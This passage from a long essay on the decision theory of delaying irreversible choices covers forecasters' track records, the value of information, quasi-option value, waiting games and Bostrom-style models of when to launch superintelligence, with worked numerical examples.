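Subtracting the technology predictions from the totals gives the last column. All three men did worse on society than on technology. This is discouraging because most of the open questions about a star settlement are about society. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also expected ground traffic to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did worst on the difficult predictions, where one of the 17 that graders could resolve came true.

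Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well as thoughtful people do at most things they try. Leech (2022), in the project's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, judged that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Neither had a benchmark, and whether a 44 per cent success rate is impressive depends on how surprising the predictions were. The software engineer Dan Luu examined other futurists and, according to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, thinks their record is quite bad overall and counts it as evidence against present attempts to predict the distant future. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* objects to the way he evaluates a track record.

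For someone about to make an irreversible choice, forecasters' confidence matters as much as their accuracy. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to score confidence, but he discusses a study of *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. About 45 per cent of its forecasts proved accurate, while the researcher Luke Muehlhauser reads the book as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence. A government that relied on such forecasts for ten irreversible choices would expect about one failure and get five or six. Accuracy can also fall quickly with distance, and nobody has a track record for forecasts a thousand years ahead. Of the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999, roughly half of those about 2009 were right or nearly right, but those about 2019 failed almost three times as often as they succeeded.

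### Whether reflection would help

People sometimes decide better when they have time to think. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards an air strike, but after several days he chose a naval blockade. His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote him and point out that if history ran ten times faster, the crisis would last 31 hours. But Kennedy's advisers all wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so their success is weak evidence about whether centuries of thought would help people who want different things.

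Careful moral reasoning has also produced views far ahead of their time. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, and a few years later he published his argument that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. He reached both conclusions by applying one principle more consistently than his contemporaries. But Aristotle also reasoned carefully, and he defended slavery. Nobody has counted how often careful thinkers improve on the moral opinion of their day, and such a count would be hard to trust because whoever made it would have to rely on their own moral views.

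Thoughtful people may also fail to agree about ethics. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers in 2020, theories based on duty, consequences and character each had support from roughly a third. Parfit thought such disagreement proved little, since few people had worked on ethics without religious assumptions until recently. That is a fair reason not to predict permanent disagreement, though it gives no reason to expect agreement.

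A more specific reason for doubt is that the conclusions people reach may depend on where they start. Suppose two people both believe that plan A is better than plan B. They also believe that adding people whose lives are worth living never makes things worse, and that things get better when welfare becomes more equal and its total rises. These beliefs conflict. If 190 billion people, each with a welfare of 0.4, are added to plan A's 10 billion, their beliefs imply that this makes nothing worse, and total welfare is now 176 billion. If everyone's welfare is then set to 1, things get better, because welfare is more equal and the total rises to 200 billion. The result is plan B, so their other beliefs imply that plan B is better than plan A.

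One of them might decide that plan B is better after all, while the other decides that adding mildly happy people can make things worse. Both would have corrected a real inconsistency, but having agreed before, they would now disagree about 200 billion lives. Which belief each gives up could depend on which argument they heard first. This kind of reflection makes each person's views more coherent but doesn't necessarily bring people closer to agreement.

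A sceptic can go further and say that if there are no moral facts, a long reflection has nothing to discover and would change people's values without improving them. *For A Deep Reflection* replies that its argument does not depend on moral realism, the view that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks. Someone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible would benefit from thinking carefully about how to do it, even if beauty is not objective.

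The reply is a good one, because people who reject moral facts can still find out that one of their values rests on a false belief, or that two of their principles conflict. They can also distinguish learning from mere change by asking whether they would have accepted the grounds for the change beforehand. A change prompted by discovering that fish feel pain could pass that test, unlike one produced by propaganda. But the reply supports less than a moral realist could claim. If reflection only works out what particular people would value on fuller consideration, its results depend on who takes part, and groups who end up disagreeing have to bargain because no further discovery would settle the matter. Reflection can still make the bargaining easier if it shows that part of the disagreement was about facts.

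### What people can learn only by acting

The commenter who warned that errors pile up in untested reasoning thought this was as true of morality as of anything else. The arithmetic supports the warning. If each step of an argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps has only about a 36 per cent chance of containing no mistake (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If reviewers caught four out of every five errors, each step would have a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the chance of a chain with no mistakes would rise to about 82 per cent.

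How well reviewers can do that depends on the subject. Mathematicians trust proofs with hundreds of steps and no experiments because strict rules determine whether each step is valid. Arguments about how settlers would govern themselves have no such rules, and reviewers who share the writer's assumptions will miss the same mistakes the writer did. A conclusion is safer when several short arguments support it independently than when it depends on a single long chain, but such conclusions are rarer in this field.

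*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods what people will come to know. If Popper was right, the alliance could not learn from an information-gathering phase what its settlements would be like in five thousand years. It could still establish conditional claims, for instance that whoever first holds a star system can keep it if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Popper's argument, if correct, also gives the alliance more reason to avoid plans that work only if its forecasts are right.

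In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the practical difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs are an example. In 1930 manufacturers could easily have chosen another refrigerant, but nobody had a reason to. By the time scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, refrigerators and spray cans all over the world depended on them. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

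They managed it because chemists could supply substitutes and factories could switch to them. With a settlement fleet, people would lose almost all control at launch, just when they would start to learn from experience. The objection that people learn by acting is therefore strongest for choices they can reverse and weakest for the choices described in premise 1. Collingridge advised preferring options that are easy to correct if they turn out badly, which for settlement would mean trying it on a small scale first.

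But a small trial can leave out what people need to know. A self-governing town on the Moon could show whether a proposed constitution was workable in a closed habitat, but not how settlers behave once nobody can reach them for decades, because the Moon is little more than a second from Earth by radio. Trials might do better at revealing what a way of life is like. Ji cites the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can work towards a value they do not yet fully understand. Someone who wants to love opera, for example, starts by listening and gradually understands more of what there is to love. A society might explore digital life in a similar way, through reversible steps. Each step would also change the people taking it, though, and after enough steps perhaps nobody would want to go back.

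### Whether gathering information is itself safe

People can't foresee the distant effects of gathering information any better than those of other actions. A research programme on space settlement might produce wiser leaders. It might also show how to seize whole star systems with few resources, and the least scrupulous group would use that method first.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways people can be clueless about the effects of their actions. If you help a stranger across the road, the short delay may change whom the stranger meets, and so whether a tyrant is born centuries later. You have no reason to think the delay more likely to cause such a birth than to prevent one, so you can reasonably treat the possibilities as cancelling out. She called this *simple* cluelessness. *Complex* cluelessness is worse, because people have substantial reasons on both sides and no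 clear way to weigh them. The research programme looks like a complex case.

DiGiovanni uses unawareness to argue for a stronger conclusion. In his view, people who prefer one action to another for the good of everyone it could affect need grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds for either action. He thinks people's understanding is that coarse for any action's consequences across the whole cosmos. He is not persuaded that unknown effects cancel out. Discovering a new possible effect should also change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, so he sees no reason why the good and the bad should balance exactly.

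*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sets out a way to compare actions that allows for this. Each action gets a range of expected values instead of a single one, covering every plausible way of valuing vaguely understood outcomes. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every one of those ways. Suppose waiting to learn beats settling now by 40 units on the most favourable assumptions and loses by 5 on the least favourable. The difference then runs from −5 to +40, and neither action is better. If waiting turns out to have a guaranteed extra benefit of 1 unit, the range becomes −4 to +41, which still includes zero, so neither action is better even now. The same small benefit would have made waiting better if the two actions had been exactly equal.

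This should worry defenders of learning first, because DiGiovanni relies partly on the same kind of evidence as premise 2. People who tried hard to do good have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. If that record weakens the case for settling now, it also weakens the case for waiting.

Several competition essays published on the EA Forum try to solve this problem. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates knowing enough to trust a best guess from knowing too little. DiGiovanni answers that people know too little when arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details would change the comparison. People applying this principle could still disagree about which choices are arbitrary. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions rather than with total welfare everywhere.

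*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* observes that DiGiovanni's own test is the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, which people may be able to reach indirectly. This seems promising for defenders of learning first, since people who wait and study should become more like that evaluator. DiGiovanni's reply to similar appeals to deference is that a principle telling people to defer does not show which option has better expected consequences given what they know now. Waiting also has its own effects, some of which may be bad whatever the later evaluator decides.

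The best reply to DiGiovanni gives up the claim that gathering information does the most good across the whole future, and defends gathering information on narrower grounds. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement at a scale where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success. Engineers testing whether a probe obeys a recall order are in that position, as are inspectors testing whether they can detect a treaty breach. He also accepts that other values still guide action when the total consequences do not, and he leaves room for the view that his argument doesn't apply to some cautious steps, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer. It may be enough to appeal to the ordinary moral rule that people shouldn't do something irreversible to billions of others when they can't tell whether it will help or harm and could still find out more.

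A critic can answer that delay also affects people without their consent, for example if a catastrophe comes while they wait. The defense of delay is therefore strongest for inquiry that changes little else. A study of why some constitutions last longer than others carries few risks. An enforced worldwide ban on launches would require a powerful authority and be one of the largest political changes in history, and its supporters would know about as little about where it would lead as the settlers knew about where they were going.

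## What information is worth before an irreversible choice

Premise 4 of the argument for learning first is that the value of what people would learn outweighs the losses from delay. To test it, we need to measure learning and delay on the same scale. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after she hears some news than by choosing today, averaged over all the news she might hear. The news has value only if some of what she might hear would change her choice.

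### Two paths

Suppose a civilisation can take one of two paths. Path A, rapid settlement of the galaxy, is irreversible. It is worth 100 if the settlements turn out to be stable and 20 if they don't, and the probability that they will be stable is 0.6. Path B, a slower expansion under a common law, is worth 60 for certain. If the civilisation has to commit now, it should take A, because A's expected value is higher than 60:

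0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

If it could first learn whether the settlements would be stable, it would take A after good news and B after bad news:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84.

The information is therefore worth 16. All of this comes from the 40 per cent of cases in which the civilisation now takes B and gets 60 instead of taking A and getting 20.

If waiting destroys a fraction *d* of the value of either path, waiting is better as long as 84(1 − *d*) is more than 68, which means *d* must be below 16/84, or about 19 per cent. How many years of study this allows depends on how fast waiting destroys value.

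Real inquiry is seldom conclusive. If a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, it will report that settlements are stable with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The civilisation then takes A, and otherwise it takes B, for an expected value of

0.48 × 100 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.44 × 60 = 76.

| Chance that the study is right | Expected value after the study | Value of information | Largest loss from delay worth accepting |
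|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68 | 0 | 0% |
| 70% | 72 | 4 | 5.6% |
| 80% | 76 | 8 | 10.5% |
| 90% | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| 100% | 84 | 16 | 19% |

A study that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing here, even though it is better than a coin toss. A discouraging report would lower the probability that settlements are stable from 0.6 to 0.5. Path A would then be worth 60, the same as B, so the civilisation would have no reason to switch. Information is also worth little to people who are already nearly certain. If the civilisation had started out 95 per cent confident of stability, even a perfect study would have been worth only 2.

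Irreversibility matters because it prevents the civilisation from acting on what it learns after choosing. If the civilisation could leave A without loss, and the news would arrive whether or not it waited, it could start A at once, switch to B on bad news and still get 84, so it would have no reason to wait. If leaving A reduced the value it got by 10, starting at once would yield 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, and waiting would be better only if the delay reduced expected value by less than about 5 per cent.

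These figures depend on people being able to list the possible outcomes and value them on one scale, but much of what people don't know is how to do this. The example therefore illustrates how premise 4 works but doesn't show that it is true.

### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out this reasoning for the natural environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness that could never be restored. They showed that someone who expects to learn more about the benefits of preserving it has a stronger reason to hold off than someone who ignores that prospect, even if neither is averse to risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

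The extra reason to hold back is now called *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It equals the value of holding back when learning will follow minus the value of holding back when it won't. If delay itself loses no value, the two-path example gives 84 − 68 = 16, the same as the value of information.

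The two measures differ once waiting reduces the value of the outcome. If waiting loses 10 per cent, holding back is worth 0.9 × 84 = 75.6 with learning and 0.9 × 68 = 61.2 without it, so quasi-option value is 14.4. But without the chance to learn, the better choice would be to commit now and get 68, so the value of information is only 7.6. Citing 14.4 as the benefit of waiting would nearly double the true figure. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that the two quantities are distinct but that the value of information bounds quasi-option value. In a yes-or-no choice like this one, the value of information never exceeds quasi-option value.

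Hanemann also found that some of these conclusions change when people can develop part of the land. That matters most when they can learn only by developing. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out, Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Suppose instead that nobody can find out whether settlements are stable without founding some. If the civilisation irrevocably committed a tenth of its stars to path A and learned the truth from them, it could expect

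0.1 × 68 + 0.9 × 84 = 82.4,

compared with 68 if it held back and learned nothing. The value of information then favours a small irreversible step, as long as the settlers can't harm the other nine tenths.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a decider's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Let *p* stand for each report the decider might receive, P(p) for its probability, *a* for each act open to her, and EU for expected utility. The theorem is then

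Σ P(p) × max EU(a given p) ≥ max EU(a),

where the sum runs over the possible reports and each maximum is over the acts. On the left, she picks the best act after each report. On the right, she picks one act for all of them. Someone who has heard a report can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway, so on average hearing it can't make her worse off. The report may still mislead her. In 8 per cent of cases, the study that is right 80 per cent of the time sends the civilisation down path A when the settlements are unstable. Committing at once does so in 40 per cent of cases.

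Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* sets out what the proof assumes. Looking must involve no loss, including of time or opportunities, and must not affect the events that determine whether an act succeeds. The decider must maximise expected utility and update by *conditionalising*, which means adopting the probabilities she previously assigned on the supposition that the report was true. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, relaxed the last condition somewhat by extending the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes the standard view that apparent exceptions merely involve an overlooked loss from learning.

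Ahmed and Salow dispute that view with the example of an unmarked clock. Its single hand points in one of 60 directions, and someone who glances at it can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. For 60 cents she can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or the same bet on even. Before looking, she gives each bet a 50 per cent chance of winning, so she buys neither. After looking, she is 67 per cent confident of even, because two of the three remaining positions are even, so she bets on even and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand is, so looking always costs her 60 cents.

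The example depends on her not knowing exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that it was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53. One can object that a person who glances at a clock would put most of her confidence in the middle position, which would make looking worthwhile. But the difficulty could arise in a long inquiry, where participants may be unable to tell how much they have learned.

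A larger problem for a choice about the long-run path is that gathering information can affect the outcome. If one state surveys nearby stars to see whether they are worth claiming, its rivals may launch before it has finished. The survey could then do harm even if it cost nothing.

The theorem also doesn't cover people who use ranges of probabilities, as DiGiovanni recommends when people understand the consequences poorly. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and you give heads a probability of 0.5. You then learn that it landed heads if and only if some unrelated claim is true, and you have no idea how likely that claim is. Your probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who judges bets by their worst case might reasonably have preferred not to learn this.

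Good also assumes a single decider whose aims stay the same. Over a long delay, power may pass to people with other aims. If the new rulers learned the truth and always took the path that present people would like less, the outcome would be worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 to present people. If the probability of such a takeover is *r*, waiting is worth 84 − 40*r*, which is less than 68 when *r* is above 0.4. Gloor's doubt about whether wise people will be in charge therefore affects how much information is worth.

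### Why expecting to learn does not always favour caution

Caution can mean holding back from a dangerous path, or it can mean spending now to guard against a possible harm. The prospect of learning can make such spending less attractive. Suppose a defence costs 10 to build now or 15 to build later, and the threat has a 50 per cent chance of being real, in which case it would do 30 worth of damage. If people will learn nothing before the later date, they should build now, because going without would cost 15 on average. If research will show by then whether the threat is real, they should wait, because they will pay 15 only half the time, or 7.5 on average. Like settlement, building the defence early is irreversible, since nobody can recover the money if the threat turns out not to be real.

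In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein published a general test for whether the prospect of better information should make people take a smaller or larger first step. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies it to substances that may turn out to be toxic. Let J(x, p) be the best future value people can achieve after a first step of size *x* if their later belief is *p*. Better information spreads out later beliefs without changing their average. If the increase in J from a slightly larger first step is a *concave* function of *p*, meaning its curve bends downwards, spreading out the beliefs lowers its average, and people should take a smaller first step. If the curve bends upwards, they should take a larger one.

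In the two-path example, committing to A instead of holding back changes the future value by the smaller of 80p − 40 and zero, where p is the probability that settlements are stable. This change is a concave function of p. At p = 0.6, it is zero if people will learn nothing more, but if they will learn the truth, it averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−40) = −16. This average is the quasi-option value with the sign reversed, so learning favours holding back. In many other problems, it is hard to tell whether the function is concave or convex.

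Gollier and colleagues consider a substance that is useful today but builds up and may do harm later, as carbon dioxide does. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects science to improve. That society has a reason to use more now, because it can cut back efficiently once it knows how bad the damage is. It also has a reason to use less now, because its later consumption will depend on what it discovers, which makes its future more variable, and it may want to prepare for that.

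Which reason is stronger depends on the shape of the function *v* that relates consumption to welfare. *Absolute risk aversion*, −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. *Prudence*, −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that better information leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion. For a common family of functions, this means that each doubling of consumption must add more to welfare than the last. Many economists assume that each doubling adds less, which implies that a society that expects to learn should take fewer precautions today. Adding an irreversibility constraint to the model changes this result little.

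Gollier and Treich later concluded that the rule of keeping more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis", because effects like these can outweigh it. The two-path result still holds because A is all-or-nothing and people lose only time by holding back. It would not support setting up an expensive worldwide regime to police launches before anyone knows whether launches are dangerous, since the case for delaying the regime until then could be as strong as the case for delaying the launches.

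### Buying research piece by piece

People usually commission research one study at a time and can stop whenever they like. A study is worth doing if it costs less than the chance that it changes the choice multiplied by the gain when it does. In the two-path example, the study that is right 80 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of a discouraging result, after which path A is worth 41.8. Switching to path B then gains 18.2, so the study is worth 0.44 × 18.2 ≈ 8, as in the table.

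If people can buy more studies of the same kind, and their errors are independent, the best plan depends on the price:

- If each study costs more than 8, commit to A without any research.
- If each costs between about 4.3 and 8, buy one and follow it.
- If each costs 3, keep buying until encouraging reports outnumber discouraging ones by one, and then take A, or until discouraging reports are ahead by two, and then take B.

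At a price of 3 per study, one encouraging report is enough to choose A, because a discouraging second report would only bring the probability of stability back to 0.6, where A is still the better choice. After one discouraging report, a second study is worth its price because an encouraging result would change the choice back to A. This plan yields about 73.9 after research costs, compared with 73 from buying a single study. Whenever the plan leads to A, there is a 14 per cent chance that A is the wrong choice. If a bad outcome on A were worth much less than 20, people should demand more evidence before committing to it.

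The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of step-by-step testing in the 1940s. Austen-Smith and Martinelli (2018), in *Optimal exploration*, add the question of which option to study. In their model, each option is worth either 1 or 0. In every round, the decider either makes a final choice or pays *c* for a report about one option, which is right with probability *q*. A payoff one round later counts for only *δ* times as much. They show that research is worthwhile from some starting point only if δq is more than ½ and

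(δq − ½)² > 2δ(q − ½)c.

If reports are right 70 per cent of the time and delay loses nothing, she should never pay more than 0.10 for one. If each round of delay loses 10 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.047. If each round loses 30 per cent, she shouldn't wait even for free reports.

When two rounds of research remain and the options have unequal prospects, an optimistic decider should study her favourite option and stop if the news is good. A pessimistic one may do better to study the runner-up and stop if the news is bad, because that is likely to end the search sooner. In an example with three options and up to three rounds of research, Austen-Smith and Martinelli found that choosing immediately was best for about half of all possible starting beliefs, even though the research was cheap.

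### When each actor waits for another to go first

Delay can also last too long, because people would often prefer somebody else to run the experiment. Suppose two alliances each have to choose between A and B for their own region of space. Path A would turn out the same way for both, so whoever takes it first shows the other how it turns out. Each round of waiting loses 10 per cent of the expected value. An alliance that goes first can expect 68, and one that watches the other go first can expect 0.9 × 84 = 75.6, so each would prefer the other to go first.

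If they behave alike and neither can gain by changing its plan, each goes ahead in a given round with a probability *x* that leaves the other indifferent between going and waiting:

68 = 75.6x + 0.9 × 68 × (1 − x).

This gives x ≈ 0.47, so in 28 per cent of rounds nobody moves. With ten alliances, the figure rises to 49 per cent, because each can hope that one of the nine others will act. Each alliance can still expect only 68, so waiting cancels everything they could have gained by learning from one another. If two alliances drew lots to decide who goes first, their average would be 71.8.

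When a failure harms everyone, actors can also be too bold. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, models a series of generations that can each use a risky technology. The young get the benefit, but a catastrophe would hurt everyone alive. Suppose the benefit is 0.2, a catastrophe does each person 1 unit of harm, and a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe half the times people use it. A generation that considered only the present would use the technology if it put the chance of the technology being dangerous below 40 per cent (0.2/0.5).

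But each generation must also live with what the next one does. The young may as well take the benefit first if they expect their successors to use the technology anyway, but they may refuse to run a trial if they expect their successors to hold back unless it goes well. If the next period counts 90 per cent as much as the present one, Pitsuwan's formulas allow one stable pattern in which every generation uses the technology up to a 73 per cent chance of danger, and another in which every generation refuses above 28 per cent. A planner who cared about all generations would set the limit at about 58 per cent, since successful trials inform everyone who comes later.

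When the damage is irreversible, the possible limits fall to between 17 and 28 per cent. Pitsuwan concludes that the rush to go first disappears, since these are all below 40 per cent, but that figure leaves out the damage a generation would still suffer in old age. If that is included, a generation that ignored its successors would stop at 21 per cent, so some of the rush remains. The planner's limit falls further, to about 10 per cent, because the damage would also hurt everyone born later. In this example, every stable pattern is therefore too bold when the damage is irreversible, although some were too cautious when it was temporary.

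Even when actors do move, others may learn little from watching them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes people who choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If the first two both adopt a technology, the third should adopt it too, even if her own evidence is against it. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice, and the same is true for everyone after that. In the simplest model, if each person's evidence is right 80 per cent of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice about 14 per cent of the time, however many people take part. A large group that shared all its evidence would almost certainly choose correctly. A hundred governments that copy one another's space policies may therefore know little more than the first two did.

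### Whether information can do harm when failure is irreversible

In a January 2026 preprint, *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, Kirk argues that Good's conclusion can be reversed when failure is permanent and some beliefs lead people to take ruinous actions. Under those conditions, he argues, more precise information can make collapse more likely. His examples include bank runs, defaults and revolts.

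In a simple case, two rival states will stay at peace as long as they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the balance of power between them is stable. They now think the chance is 60 per cent, so they will stay at peace if nobody studies the question. But if a study reveals the truth, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will learn the balance is unstable and go to war. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because neither state can decide on behalf of both to ignore the study.

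The effect depends on the states' initial beliefs. If they had thought the chance of stability was 40 per cent, they would have gone to war without the study, and a truthful study would have given them a 40 per cent chance of peace. Kirk claims more generally that full transparency gives the lowest chance of survival. This requires the value of survival to be concave in beliefs around the danger point, but his proof shows the slope rising there, a sign that the curve bends upwards and so information would help.

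His main worked example has a similar problem. He calculates that two players with almost perfect information are certain to fail when their shared technology is profitable, but the probability of failure in the limit he takes is zero. The players also never gain by withdrawing, so they could keep going indefinitely however much they knew. The mechanism is real, but he does not show that irreversible failure generally makes information harmful.

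Kirk's assumptions only partly fit a whole civilisation. Extinction is permanent, and a perfect tyranny might be too. News can also provoke ruinous action, for example if a government learns that the first fleet to leave can claim everything. But Kirk holds people's strategies fixed while their information changes. A civilisation able to organise a long inquiry could agree beforehand how to respond to such news, although rival states in a crisis might not manage it. He also assumes that a central body controls what everyone can learn, which is hard when many laboratories can study the same question.

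Survival is also a poor measure of success for people choosing a long-run path. In another of Kirk's examples, a colonial power avoids revolt by staying poorly informed about how stable its colony is, and "failure" means the end of colonial rule, which the colonised people might welcome. A stable tyranny would score perfectly for survival, but the people living under it could gain a great deal from information that brought it down.

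## What waiting costs and how long it would pay

In the example of paths A and B, a civilisation that could find out whether its settlements would be stable should wait if waiting destroys less than about 19 per cent of the value at stake. How long it can wait depends on how much is lost each year. During that time, people who could have been saved die, a catastrophe may end civilisation before it chooses, and stars burn fuel that nobody uses. These losses differ enormously in size, and people who disagree about how long to wait are often counting different losses.

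### What a year of delay loses

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). These deaths count against delaying a choice only if making it sooner would prevent them. A superintelligence that cured ageing would prevent most of them, but a settlement around another star would prevent hardly any. Someone can therefore think it urgent to build superintelligence without thinking it urgent to settle the galaxy.

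The *background hazard* is the yearly chance that the prospect ends while the decider waits, through death for a person, or through extinction or permanent collapse for a civilisation. Ord's estimate of a one in six risk over the next hundred years works out at about 0.18 per cent a year. But his estimate includes risks from AI, some of which a civilisation would avoid while it held back superintelligence.

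The estimates for the third loss, unused resources, are the most startling. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion lives. If computers around the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

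Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a few decades' delay loses a tiny share of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that a utilitarian who counts every future life should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has roughly estimated that each year of delay loses a billionth of the value. The two figures agree, since at that rate 10 million years of delay would lose 1 per cent.

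If a fraction *h* of the value disappears each year, the civilisation in the two-path example can afford to wait *T* years, where

(1 − h)ᵀ = 68/84.

| Yearly loss | Longest wait for a perfect study | Longest wait for a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8 years | 4 years |
| 1% | 21 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 210 years | 110 years |
| One billionth | 210 million years | 110 million years |

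The last row applies only if nothing else can go wrong. A hazard of 0.1 per cent a year causes an expected loss a million times as large as Christiano's figure for delay, so the starlight that goes unused while we wait matters little unless the hazard is almost zero.

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years also assumes that a civilisation that avoids catastrophe now will last for a very long time. Harris reports in *Summary* that the philosopher David Thorstad found the case for reducing existential risk to be stronger when the risk is lower. If Ord's one-in-six risk recurred every century, civilisation would last about 600 more years on average, and reducing today's risk by one percentage point would be worth about six years of delay. People have reason to be very patient only if they can eventually make civilisation safe.

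### When to stop waiting

The table assumes that one study delivers its answer at the end. More often, knowledge builds up gradually, and people have to decide when they have enough. Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarises in a footnote, worked out a rule for when to launch superintelligence. In the model, safety research gradually reduces the single large risk of launching, but people are exposed to the background hazard while they wait.

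Let *S* be the chance that civilisation survives until the launch, and *a* the chance that the launch then succeeds. The chance of a good outcome is S × a. If people wait a little longer, the hazard shrinks S at the proportional rate h, and research makes *a* grow at the proportional rate a′/a, where a′ is the yearly increase in a. The product rises as long as

a′/a > h.

People should therefore wait while the chance of success grows proportionally faster than the hazard reduces the chance of reaching launch, and launch when the two rates are equal.

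Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. In the first year, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent. In the ninth year, it rises from 91.4 to 92.3 per cent, a proportional gain of about 0.94 per cent. If waiting carries a hazard of 1 per cent a year, the ninth year isn't worth waiting for.

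| Yearly hazard | Best wait | Risk left at launch | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 2.5% | 5 months | 19% | 80% |

Waiting too long can be worse than not waiting at all. At an annual hazard of 1 per cent, a civilisation that waited 29 years would have a 74 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 80 per cent if it launched at once. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the starting risk or how fast research would reduce it.

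The table also shows why different people would launch at different times. A ruler with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of being killed or overthrown, who cares only about his own prospects, would launch once the risk fell to 19 per cent. A civilisation with a hazard of 0.1 per cent should wait until the risk was below 1 per cent. If a newly published technique cut the risk from 25 to 15 per cent, the ruler would launch straight away, years before anyone who cared about the whole of civilisation would want him to.

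### Bostrom's models for people now alive

Most utilitarians count everyone who might ever live. On a *person-affecting* view, only the interests of existing people matter, or of those who will exist whatever we choose, so extinction is bad because it kills people and not because it prevents later generations from being born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and should care more about speed. His 2026 paper quantifies this tradeoff. It considers only people now alive and leaves other matters, such as future generations, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, to later work.

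Bostrom rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, because people who decline superintelligence will die anyway. His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which would mean living for about 1,400 years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

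(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97 per cent.

The limit is as high as 97 per cent mostly because of the medical advances the model assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent. The model also compares launching now with never launching, which few people recommend. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, according to Bostrom.

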